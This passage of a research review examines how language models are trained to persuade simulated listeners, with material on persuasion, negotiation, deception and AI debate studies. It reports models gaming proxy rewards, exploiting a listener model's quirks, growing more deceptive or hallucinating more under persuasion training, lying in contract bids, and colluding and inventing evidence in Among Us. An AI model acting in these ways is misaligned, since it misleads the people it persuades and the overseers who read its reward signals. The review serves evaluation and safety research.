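The test on mixed listeners favours mixed training, because its listeners resemble those in training. The listeners fitted to verdicts are a fairer test. With them, mixed training helped Llama and Qwen much more but made Mistral slightly worse. For comparison, an untrained GPT-5-mini gained 0.406 when persuading mixed listeners.

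However, some gains look too large for a listener that followed its equation. Against Bayesian listeners, the Mistral persuader with Bayesian training gained 0.500, the maximum, so GPT-5-mini ended certain of guilt in every test case of that type. A rational court that knew how the prosecution chose its presentation could not reach that certainty unless every defendant was clearly guilty. The listener is also designed to have seen all the evidence by the last round, so a true Bayesian would reach the same conclusion however the prosecution presented it. Yet the Bayesian listener's belief in guilt ended at 95 per cent with one trained Llama persuader and 99 per cent with the other.

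The persuaders had probably learned to exploit GPT-5-mini's failure to follow the equations exactly. In a separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues, language models told to reason as Bayesians were more likely to convict when the strongest evidence came first. GPT-5-mini played every listener in both training and testing, so the persuaders never faced a different model. Five of seven other models matched real verdicts more closely with equations fitted to verdicts than with personas, but the researchers did not run that check on GPT-5-mini.

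### PROBE-RPO: rewarding each change of belief

These three studies all asked the listener to state its opinion or belief. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) instead read it from the probabilities inside the model. Their method, PROBE-RPO, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to persuade a fixed 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one scenario, a hospital manager asks a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. Hidden instructions give the listener a reason to resist, such as an entrenched belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. The listener can accept, accept subject to one outside check, reject, end the conversation undecided or keep talking.

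Each conversation produces rewards as follows:

1. Before the conversation and after each of the listener's replies, the program makes a temporary copy of the exchange. In the copy it asks the listener three yes/no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it is more open to the proposal than before.
2. For each question the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the listener's next word, and subtracts the second from the first. A certain yes gives +1 and a certain no gives −1.
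3. The program averages the three results into a belief score, B, and deletes the copy. The questions therefore don't affect the real conversation.
4. The persuader's latest message earns half the change in B since the previous turn.
5. The end of the conversation earns 3 points for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A separate judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy.

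A weight, λ, sets how much the belief rewards count:

total reward = final reward + λ × sum of (B now − B before) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager wanted a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing. After two turns of questions and general argument, B was −0.98. The manager then proposed a 30-day plan without forms or committees, and B rose to 0.45, which would earn about 0.72 before weighting. Offering to let the scientist set the terms raised B to 0.94 and would earn another 0.24. Gains and losses cancel out over a conversation, so the belief rewards can't total more than 1, and the persuader can't earn more by prolonging the conversation.

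In 120 new scenarios with the same listener, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5 per cent of the time. The same model before training did so 5.0 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models, 25.8 per cent. A persuader trained with the final reward but without the belief reward reached 35.8 per cent. Adding the belief reward helped mainly by reducing the share of undecided conversations, from 39.2 to 17.5 per cent, though rejections rose from 4.2 to 9.2 per cent.

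The true advantage of the belief reward may be smaller than measured. Without it, acceptance rose from 21.7 per cent after 60 training steps to 35.8 per cent after 80, and might have kept rising with more training. The researchers also trained only one model at each weight, so chance could account for part of the difference.

### When the belief score takes over

The researchers repeated the training with different weights on the belief reward. The table gives the best result from each run. The last column shows how many conversations ended in full acceptance, counting only those in which the listener's belief score finished above 0.5.

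| Weight λ | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Average final belief score | Full acceptance among listeners who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 20.8% | +0.56 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 20.8% | +0.67 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 34.2% | +0.67 | 38.5% |

When the belief reward had a weight of 0, the persuader learned nothing from 21 per cent of groups, because all four conversations in each of them earned the same final reward. At a weight of 0.5, the belief reward distinguished between the conversations in most groups with tied final rewards.

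A weight of 1 produced a different failure. The belief score was as high as at 0.5, but full acceptance fell by almost half. The persuader had become good at raising the belief score without getting the listener to commit. If the larger weight had simply disrupted training, the belief score would have fallen too.

The belief score, a proxy for acceptance, barely distinguishes full from conditional acceptance. At a weight of λ = 0.5, belief rewards averaged 0.48 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.46 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. A listener that agrees subject to one last check has already changed its belief nearly as much as one that accepts fully, so the belief reward gives almost no incentive to turn conditional acceptance into full acceptance. The final reward differs by 2 points between these outcomes, but a larger λ makes that difference count for less.

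The two rewards also favoured different messages. Open questions about the listener's concerns were associated with the largest rises in belief but had no clear effect on acceptance. Messages that spelled out who would do what and when were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance but did worst on the belief reward. A persuader trained too heavily on belief would keep asking about the resident's concerns, such as the smell, and leave out practical details, such as the bin collection day.

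The training results did not reveal this problem. With a weight of 1, acceptance in training rose between steps 60 and 80, while acceptance in the new scenarios fell from 25.0 to 17.5 per cent. A weight of 1 also produced the highest acceptance in training of the three weights, so a developer who relied on training results would have chosen the worst one.

### Moving to new listeners

Liu and colleagues also tested the persuader on two listeners not used in its training, using 60 of the scenarios. It won full acceptance from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 75 per cent of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the training listener. The best untrained persuader in this test, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 38 per cent against a copy of itself and 28 per cent against Claude. The test did not include the untrained version of the 4-billion-parameter model, so it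 doesn't show exactly how much training added. But the trained persuader's lead is large enough to suggest that it had learned more than how to persuade one Qwen model.

The new listeners, however, had the same instructions to accept once the persuader has resolved every meaningful concern and to break off if the persuader repeats itself. The persuader's instructions explain the possible outcomes and advise it to ask about concerns first and try a different approach when an argument fails. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, success partly measures how well a persuader follows this advice. Real residents have no such instructions and might refuse a leaflet even if it answered every objection.

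The same hidden profile also produced different behaviour in different models. When the proposal threatened the listener's identity, the persuader won over the Qwen listener 65 per cent of the time but Claude only 30 per cent. When the listener had mixed feelings, it won over Qwen 12.5 per cent of the time and Claude 50 per cent. The groups are small, but the reversal suggests that a listener's resistance depends on the model as well as the profile.

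### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (October 2025) asked whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the drafts that most of a simulated audience preferred, and in some runs also on the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for problems.

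In the table, the gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 per cent.

| Task and problem | Model | Trained on | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | winners | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| | Qwen | winners and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
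| | Llama | winners | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| | Llama | winners and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | winners | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
| | Qwen | winners and comments | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | winners | 4.2 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| | Llama | winners and comments | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | winners | 5.4 | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% |
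| | Qwen | winners and comments | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | winners | 2.8 | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% |
| | Llama | winners and comments | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The paper's abstract combines numbers from different runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with that sales increase had only a 5.7 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, the 4.9 per cent gain in votes comes from a Llama run, while the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation and the 12.5 per cent rise in populist language come from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from the same run.

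The relative changes also make rare problems sound common. Misrepresentation rose 14 per cent, but that means only about three more sales pitches in 1,024 contained it. The 189 per cent rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is more serious.

Most of the runs made the models less honest despite instructions to be faithful, but the results don't support a fixed trade-off between winning and honesty. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half in a run that barely increased its sales, while Llama won more contests on social media as its disinformation fell.

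GPT-4o's checks were narrow. It counted any message containing a number missing from the source as disinformation. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. This check would miss an invented quotation but flag a correct figure from elsewhere. For sales, GPT-4o checked whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive practices, which is not quite the same as checking for false claims.

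The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. The first audience had short biographies, and one of the two printed examples describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The average gains were larger in every task, but disinformation no longer rose on average in the election task, and its average rise on social media fell from 71 to 9 per cent. Misrepresentation still increased by 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent. GPT-4o mini played both audiences, so the difference came from the descriptions alone.

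### The test on people

El and Zou then tested the Llama model trained on winning sales pitches and comments with human participants. They showed participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written before training and one after, and asked, "Which description would make you more likely to buy the product?" After excluding inattentive participants, they had 925 choices from 38 people. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times, or 56.2 per cent of the time. The same model had won 55.9 per cent of the time with the simulated audience.

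The researchers' significance test treats the 925 choices as independent and puts the probability of such a result arising by chance alone at less than one in 5,000. But about 19 people judged each pair, and a description that appeals to one of them probably appeals to others. A correlation of 0.1 between choices about the same pair would reduce the z-score from 3.8 to about 2.3, which is still significant. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce it to about 1.8, just short of the usual standard. The evidence that people preferred the trained model's descriptions is therefore reasonable but weaker than the test suggests.

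A stated preference between two descriptions is also weak evidence of whether someone would buy. Nobody spent any money, and participants could not answer that neither description would persuade them. If one description made a person 2 per cent likely to buy and the other 3 per cent, the person would choose the second but almost certainly buy nothing. The question measured perceived persuasiveness, and without a control group the study could not calculate a change in attitude.

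Participants chose between the descriptions without seeing the original product information, so they had no easy way to spot an invented feature. In another of the paper's examples, a model trained in this way described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product information did not mention. People may have preferred some descriptions because of claims like this. A shopper who found that the case was hard plastic might return it, but neither the simulated audience nor the survey could measure that.

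### What simulated audiences can and cannot establish

Simulated audiences are useful for comparing training methods. Liu and colleagues could change the weight on belief, keep everything else the same and trace how the persuader's behaviour changed. A similar experiment with people would need thousands of conversations for each weight. At the reported speed, a *ToMAP* training run takes about 22 hours on five graphics cards. Researchers can also study how a persuader learns to spread disinformation without exposing voters to it.

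Simulated audiences can also reveal failures. If a model learns to make false claims even when its instructions forbid them, developers have good reason to check for such claims before release.

The simulation may sometimes be close to the real task. Both *ToMAP* and El and Zou point out that companies increasingly use language models to deal with customers or to shop on their behalf. If only a shopping assistant will read a sales pitch, a model is the right audience, provided the test uses the same models that shoppers use.

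Experiments with simulated audiences can't establish how large an effect would be on people. It isn't known what change in residents' opinions would correspond to a 19-point rise in a Qwen model's agreement, or to a 52.5 per cent acceptance rate from a listener with a scripted decision procedure. The ranking of persuaders is also uncertain, because it can change with the listener. In *ToMAP*, the trained Qwen persuader moved the Qwen listener more than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o moved the Phi-4 listener more. These results don't show which persuader would do better with people.

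The close match between 55.9 and 56.2 per cent is the best evidence that gains in simulation can carry over to people. But it comes from one model and one task, and the uncertainty in the human result is at least three points either way. El and Zou did not test whether voters or social media users preferred the trained models' messages. The council could reasonably use simulated residents to discard weak training methods, but it would still have to show leaflets from the remaining methods to real residents before concluding that any of them worked.

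## Self-play experiments in which the other side learns too

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had one chatbot sell a balloon to another. The seller opened at 20 dollars and the buyer at 10. After each game a third model, the critic, gave one of the players three suggestions for getting a better price, and that player bargained again with the suggestions and its earlier conversations in its prompt. Although the title mentions self-play, only that player learned, and no model's weights changed. Its rival was always GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started each game with no memory of the previous one.

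One round of feedback raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average selling price from $16.26 to $17.03 and Claude 1.3's from $15.40 to $16.98. Suggestions picked at random from ten the researchers had written worked about as well, so the critic's analysis of the particular game may have added little. Some models could not take part. One from Cohere turned down $10 but accepted $8, and one from AI21 ignored the advice. Only GPT-4 kept improving over five rounds. Sellers that held out for higher prices lost more deals.

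Later researchers trained the models' weights and let both sides change.

### Why both sides rarely learned at once

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. When the researchers then trained both networks with reinforcement learning, the networks drifted away from human language, so the researchers stopped updating one of them.

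The trained network beat the frozen one by 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. Reinforcement learning also lowered the rate at which it reached agreement with people from 77 per cent to 67. Some of the networks learned to ask for an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the same game with GPT-3.5 on both sides. In each round the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations that had scored above average. They varied what each player was trying to maximise:

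reward = own points + λ × the other player's points

With λ at 0, each player plays only for its own points. Over up to ten rounds, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. With λ at 1, the players share a goal, and the average score with people rose from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19. This is unusually good evidence for self-play, because 60 people played with the models in 1,175 games.

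Most of the improvement came from learning to reach valid agreements. With λ at 0, the original model reached one with people in 13 per cent of games, and the trained model did so in 77 per cent. Liao and colleagues saw little sign of better negotiating tactics. Fine-tuning on 300 games between people raised the model's score in games with people from 0.7 to 4.8, and self-play after that added less than a point.

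With λ at −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play made the model better at reaching deals with itself, but it did not improve against GPT-4. A sensible opponent has no reason to accept a deal that puts it 3 points behind when it would lose nothing by refusing.

A model can also stop learning from self-play. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a trading game whose rules determine the winner. Its training reward rose while its win rate against a fixed Gemini model collapsed. The two copies of the Qwen model had begun to end nearly every game the same way, and reinforcement learning gets no signal from identical results, just as it gets none from four leaflets with equal scores.

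Their remedy keeps two running averages of the results, one of which responds faster than the other. When the averages converge, training has stagnated. The method then reduces the credit for the most common result and increases it for rare ones:

strength of correction = stagnation × √(1 − variety of results)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. If wins, draws and losses are equally common, variety is 1 and there is no correction. If training has fully stagnated and 98 per cent of games are draws, the correction is at 95 per cent of full strength. The average win rate against three outside models was 32 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the best earlier method. In a harder version of the game that the model had not trained on, the lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points (15.4 against 14.5 per cent).

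### IB-RL: a salesperson and a customer that learn together

The most direct test of a learning audience comes from ByteDance. In *IB-RL*, published in August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues set out to stop persuaders from relying on one opponent's habits. They prove that the drop in average reward when the opponent changes equals

covariance(reward, 1 − w)

where w is how many times as likely a conversation is with new opponents as with the training one. Suppose that a simulated resident complains about the smell of the food bin in half of its conversations, and that the persuader wins those and loses the rest. If new residents mention the smell only a fifth of the time, its success rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The formula follows from the definitions, so it describes the problem without showing that a learning opponent would solve it.

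Fixed opponents don't always cause such a drop. The gains in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* carried over to listeners from two other model families. Wang, Cai and colleagues cite *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) as an example of fixed-opponent training, and that paper reports that its negotiator also did well against stronger opponents it had not trained against.

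The main task in *IB-RL* is a phone call to someone who has enquired about a car. The sales agent tries to get permission to add the person on the messaging app WeChat. Both sides start as Qwen models fine-tuned on about 50,000 transcripts of real sales calls, and training then repeats these steps:

1. The two models hold several calls based on the same customer profile.
2. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the judge, scores each call twice. The sales agent's score depends mostly on the outcome, and the customer's on how realistic and reasonable its behaviour was.
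3. The program compares each side's scores only with that side's scores in other calls, and changes only the probabilities of the words that side produced.
4. One side sometimes faces an earlier version of the other.
5. The customer updates half as often as the sales agent and with a tenth of the learning rate.

Reinforcement learning improved the agent only when the two sides had separate rewards. When both received the same reward, they settled into routines that raised the reward without making more real progress, and the agent succeeded with 38 per cent of test customers, down from 63 per cent before reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 79 per cent using separate rewards with a shared average, and 90 per cent using the full method.

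The researchers also removed the pool of old opponents and the slower customer updates at the same time. The sales agent's reward began to collapse after about 25 rounds, and its speech decayed into repetitive templates. This shows that at least one of the two measures was necessary, but not which one.

### Results on simulated calls

The test used 500 new customer profiles, with three calls to each. The headline figure is the share of customers with at least one successful call. The paper also gives the shares with at least two successes and with three. The table includes the average success rate per call, which is the sum of the three shares divided by three.

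| Sales agent | At least one success in three calls | Success per call | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| 4B, fixed Qwen customer | 37.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| 4B, fixed DeepSeek customer | 22.4% | 9.1% | 25.5% |
| 4B, learning customer | 53.4% | 22.9% | 28.6% |
| 9B, before reinforcement learning | 62.8% | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| 9B, fixed Qwen customer | 78.8% | 42.9% | 13.5% |
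| 9B, fixed DeepSeek customer | 84.6% | 52.9% | 9.9% |
| 9B, three fixed customers | 64.2% | 31.5% | 8.5% |
| 9B, learning customer | 89.6% | 58.9% | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2, prompted only | 85.4% | 54.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted only | 83.6% | 50.2% | 26.8% |

The larger co-trained agent won over 89.6 per cent of customers at least once, compared with 84.6 per cent for the best fixed-customer agent and 85.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best prompted model. Its per-call success rate was 5 or 6 points higher than each of theirs. The paper's table lists odds ratios for the share of customers won over at least once, but the ratios match the per-call rates. Measured per call, the lead over the best fixed-customer agent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

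The comparison with the fixed Qwen customer shows the effect of learning more clearly, because the co-trained customer started from the same kind of model. Letting the customer learn raised success per call from 42.9 to 58.9 per cent. The small customer that learned was also a better training partner than a much stronger fixed customer.

Training against three fixed customers in rotation hardly improved the starting model. Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that variety can't replace an opponent that changes gradually. That is a broad conclusion from one combination of three models. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a mixture of listeners usually made persuaders more robust. Cheng and colleagues' listeners all ran on the same model but weighed evidence differently, which may have made the mixture easier to learn from.

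GPT-5.5 played every customer in the test, following a written profile and a list of rules for adjusting its willingness, trust and patience. A call counted as a success when GPT-5.5 recorded that the customer had confirmed adding the contact. GLM-5.2 checked these records against the customer's words, and two people read 200 of the calls. Each of them agreed with the recorded outcome 92 per cent of the time. This shows that the simulated customer's words usually amounted to consent. The test did not measure whether a person would have consented after the same sales pitch, and the researchers list tests with people as future work.

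### Persuasion and false claims

The hallucination rate reflects false claims by the sales agent. GPT-5.5 checked the agent's claims against the information the agent had received about the car. For the small model, the rate was 28.6 per cent with a learning customer and 9.7 per cent with the fixed Qwen customer. The agent that won over the most customers also made the most false claims.

A learning customer is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since training against a fixed DeepSeek customer produced a false-claim rate of 25.5 per cent. In the larger model, training against the learning customer led to fewer false claims than training against the fixed Qwen customer, but the rate still rose from 2.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 8.5 per cent after it.

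The test gave the customer little chance to punish a lie. It could not see the car's records, and its instructions left factual conflicts to a later audit. Its rules added 0.08 to willingness and 0.07 to trust when the agent gave concrete information, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the agent admitted uncertainty and offered to check. An agent that invented a mileage figure could therefore do better than one that admitted not knowing it. (The customer did lose trust over exaggerated guarantees or a false claim to have the lowest price.)

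The true rates may be higher, because the audit instructions printed in the paper count a claim as false only if it contradicts a fact the agent was given. If the reported rates follow those instructions, they leave out anything the agent made up about details it wasn't given.

### Did co-training prevent a collapse?

The second task was the game of books, hats and balls, where rules set the rewards instead of a judge. The table shows how often the larger models reached agreement.

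| Negotiator | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its training opponent | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against fixed Qwen | 79.4% | 59.6% | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| Trained against fixed DeepSeek | 88.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Co-trained, first agent | 94.8% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 71.9% |
| Co-trained, second agent | 92.9% | 92.7% | 97.4% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5.2, prompted only | 95.2% | 84.4% | – | 95.2% |
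| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted only | 84.4% | 75.3% | – | 75.3% |

Both co-trained agents reached agreement with the two outside models more often than either fixed-opponent agent did. With DeepSeek, they did so more often than even the agent that had trained against it. A negotiator can reach agreement by conceding everything, so the points each agent earned also matter. With failed deals counted as zero, the co-trained agents averaged 5.6 and 6.3 points out of 10 against GLM-5.2, compared with 5.2 for the better fixed-opponent agent. This improvement is smaller than the agreement rates suggest.

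The paper's introduction treats the fixed-opponent agents' low scores against their own copies as evidence that they had learned one opponent's habits, and claims that co-trained agents "show no such collapse". The results contradict that claim. The co-trained agents' agreement fell from 97.4 per cent with each other to an average of 71.3 per cent with copies of themselves. This drop of 26 points was smaller than the fixed-opponent agents' drops of 33 and 40 points. A later passage acknowledges that the two co-trained agents had adapted to each other's conventions.

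Pairing a model with a copy of itself is also a poor test of overfitting, because some negotiators clash with others like themselves. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no training on this game, reached agreement with itself only 75 per cent of the time. Among the smaller co-trained models, copies agreed about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for training partners.

The results with outside opponents are better evidence, but they only partly support the diagnosis that training against a fixed opponent causes overfitting. The larger agent trained against fixed Qwen lost 10 points of agreement with GLM-5.2 and 30 with DeepSeek. But the larger agent trained against fixed DeepSeek did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which it hadn't faced in training, than with DeepSeek. Overfitting therefore seems to depend on which fixed opponent is used.

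### Training the listener on the truth

In the sales task the customer learned but the judge stayed the same. An experiment with the party game Among Us came closer to retraining the judge. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to play a group of crewmates, one of whose fellow players is secretly an impostor. After each message in a discussion, the program asks every surviving crewmate whom it suspects. The speaker's reward is

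B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates assign to the real impostor. If three crewmates move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the speaker earns 0.6. The impostor earns the opposite.

The listeners' beliefs therefore act as the judge, which keeps learning. After every message, training also pushes each listener towards naming the real impostor, whose identity is available to the program. A speaker can't rely for long on a trick that makes listeners suspect the wrong player, because the listeners would learn to discount it.

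The full method won about twice as many games as ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from training the listeners, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent against impostors that had also trained to mislead them.

At first the crewmates colluded by staying silent and voting out whoever spoke. This worked almost perfectly until an impostor learned to keep quiet as well. The researchers prevented this collusion by freezing one crewmate, so that the others had to cooperate with a player that did not share their convention. The crewmates also made up evidence to get the impostor voted out. Training listeners on the truth gave them little reason to distrust false evidence, because the accusations it supported were usually right.

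### What a learning opponent leaves to the judge

In the sales experiment, training against an opponent that also learned helped the persuader do better with a customer that neither side had met. But DeepSeek V4 Pro judged both sides throughout. If it wrongly rates doubtful residents as realistic when they give in after hearing three statistics, the simulated residents will learn to give in at that point, and the persuader will learn to supply three statistics. The customer's realism score rose from about 0.63 to 0.85 during training, but no one checked whether its behaviour had become more like that of real customers.

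A rival doesn't necessarily expose dishonesty either. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models bid for contracts from a client played by GPT-4o, which could not see the bidders' abilities. Each model reviewed one session and rewrote its own strategy. Across six models given no instructions about honesty, the average win rate rose from 6 to 37 per cent, and the average share of turns containing deception rose from 48 to 63 per cent. The client never learned who had lied, so the bidders faced no penalty for lying.

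The paper overstates its result when it concludes that deception is the winning strategy. Gemini won every bid after revising its strategy under instructions to favour honesty. These bids weren't honest either, though. Fewer of their turns contained deception, but the auditor, also GPT-4o, counted more false claims in total than without the instructions. The experiment therefore can't show how an honest bidder would have done.

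Letting the opponent challenge false claims may help more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this with a frozen judge and two debaters that share a model.

Changing the simulated audience during training does not by itself add new information about people. In *EAU* (2026), a separate model revises the simulated user while the agent trains, using the agent's conversations and training statistics. *MIMESIS* (2026) learns its simulated user from human conversations but freezes it before the agent starts training.

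The council could combine the two approaches by retraining the simulated resident between rounds to predict which real households start using the food bin. The households' behaviour would then be the training signal, as the impostor's identity is in Among Us. It would be slower and noisier than the impostor's identity, which is available immediately, because a household may take weeks to change its habits and may do so for reasons unrelated to the leaflet.

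## Debate experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody can say whether a simulated customer should have agreed to a follow-up contact. A separate line of research uses questions with known answers. Two models argue for different answers before a less informed judge, and the researchers check the judge's choice against the known answer. They can therefore measure how often a debater wins separately from how often the judge is right.

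Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Training models to win should help the judge if that assumption is true, but should make the models better at lying if it is false.

A debater's win rate can rise whether the judge becomes more or less accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When two copies of a debater meet, the usual Elo formula gives the judge's expected accuracy from the gap between these ratings.

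Suppose a debater starts with a rating of 1,000 both when it argues for the right answer and when it argues for the wrong one, so the judge is right half the time when the debater faces itself. If training raises both ratings by 200 points, the debater beats its old self in 76 per cent of debates, but the judge is still right half the time when the trained debater faces itself. If training adds 300 points to the rating for right answers and 100 to the rating for wrong ones, the judge's accuracy rises to 76 per cent.

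### Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments

Khan and colleagues used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters, but not the judge, could read the story. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the accurate ones, and the judge was told to trust only the marked ones.

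In the main experiment, which used best-of-n, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second copy of the model, which like the judge hadn't seen the story, picked the version it rated most likely to convince the judge. For comparison, the researchers also tested "consultancy", in which a single persuader argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, while the judge asks questions. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

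| Judge | No help | Lone persuader | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5 per cent, so debate closed most of the gap for a judge that couldn't.

The researchers then compared 20 debaters of varying skill, built from four language models with different amounts of selection. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer, and judges were more accurate when they watched them. This also held when the judge was a different model from the one that selected the arguments. But selection helped lone persuaders more when they were wrong, so the judge's accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers because of their earlier training, and that selection let them find deceptive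 arguments for wrong ones.

The human results come from 21 trained judges who made 953 judgments in the final test. Letting them question the debaters did not improve their accuracy. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

The verified quotations probably account for much of this success. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater on the wrong side could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Readers of a council leaflet rarely have a program that checks its claims. Selecting from 16 drafts is also mild optimisation, and the over-optimisation curves described earlier suggest that harm may appear only under much stronger optimisation.

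### Training debaters by self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used the same kind of questions but changed the debater's weights. According to them, similar experiments that Anthropic described in 2023 did not significantly improve accuracy.

The debater was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with lone persuaders 72 per cent of the time when they were right only half the time. At each turn in a debate against its own copy, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The debate then continued separately from each speech, and the judge's average confidence in that side at the end became the speech's score. A modified form of DPO trained the debater towards this target:

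P(speech 1 is better) = σ(7 × (score 1 − score 2))

Speeches scored 0.9 and 0.2 give a target of 99 per cent, while speeches scored 0.56 and 0.54 give 53 per cent. The debater trained on these targets beat one trained by ordinary DPO, which ignores the size of the difference in scores, at least about two-thirds of the time.

After two rounds of training, the debater won 82.5 per cent of the time against its earlier version, which had only imitated existing debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the right answers. That gain is small compared with the large improvement in winning, but with 433 test questions it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

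Training a single persuader with no opponent in the same way raised the share of its cases that the judge accepted from 36 to about 50 per cent. The judge's accuracy did not improve, and averaged 68 per cent across the training. If it was 68 per cent at both the start and the end, the judge's acceptance of right answers rose from 54 to 68 per cent and of wrong answers from 18 to 32 per cent, which means the persuader improved equally at arguing for both.

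After training, the debater also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The lone persuader seemed to quote less, though that result was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. An untrained GPT-4o also judged the same models. Its verdicts on the debaters' success had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the training judge. For the lone persuaders the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what convinced one particular judge.

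The researchers expected rebuttals to explain the advantage of debate, but found little sign of it. They compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One lone persuader | 68% |
| Two lone persuaders on opposite sides, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two persuaders, judged together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

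Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, produced the same accuracy as two-round debates. A resident who read the best leaflet for the food bin and the best one against it might therefore gain most of the benefit of a debate, if both contained checkable evidence.

Debate may work especially well for reading comprehension questions. Arnesen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues (2024) reproduced the benefit of debate on these questions but not on other kinds.

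### Rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth

Neither study compared training for persuasion with training for truth. Reedi and colleagues made that comparison with the prompt tournaments described earlier, again using questions about stories. In the persuasion version, a prompt's rating rose when it won a debate. In the truth version, two prompts argued for opposite answers but were rated as a team, and their rating rose when the judge picked the right answer. The rules and models were otherwise the same.

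The researchers then measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the questions used in the tournament minus accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap means the prompts had adapted to particular questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen model.

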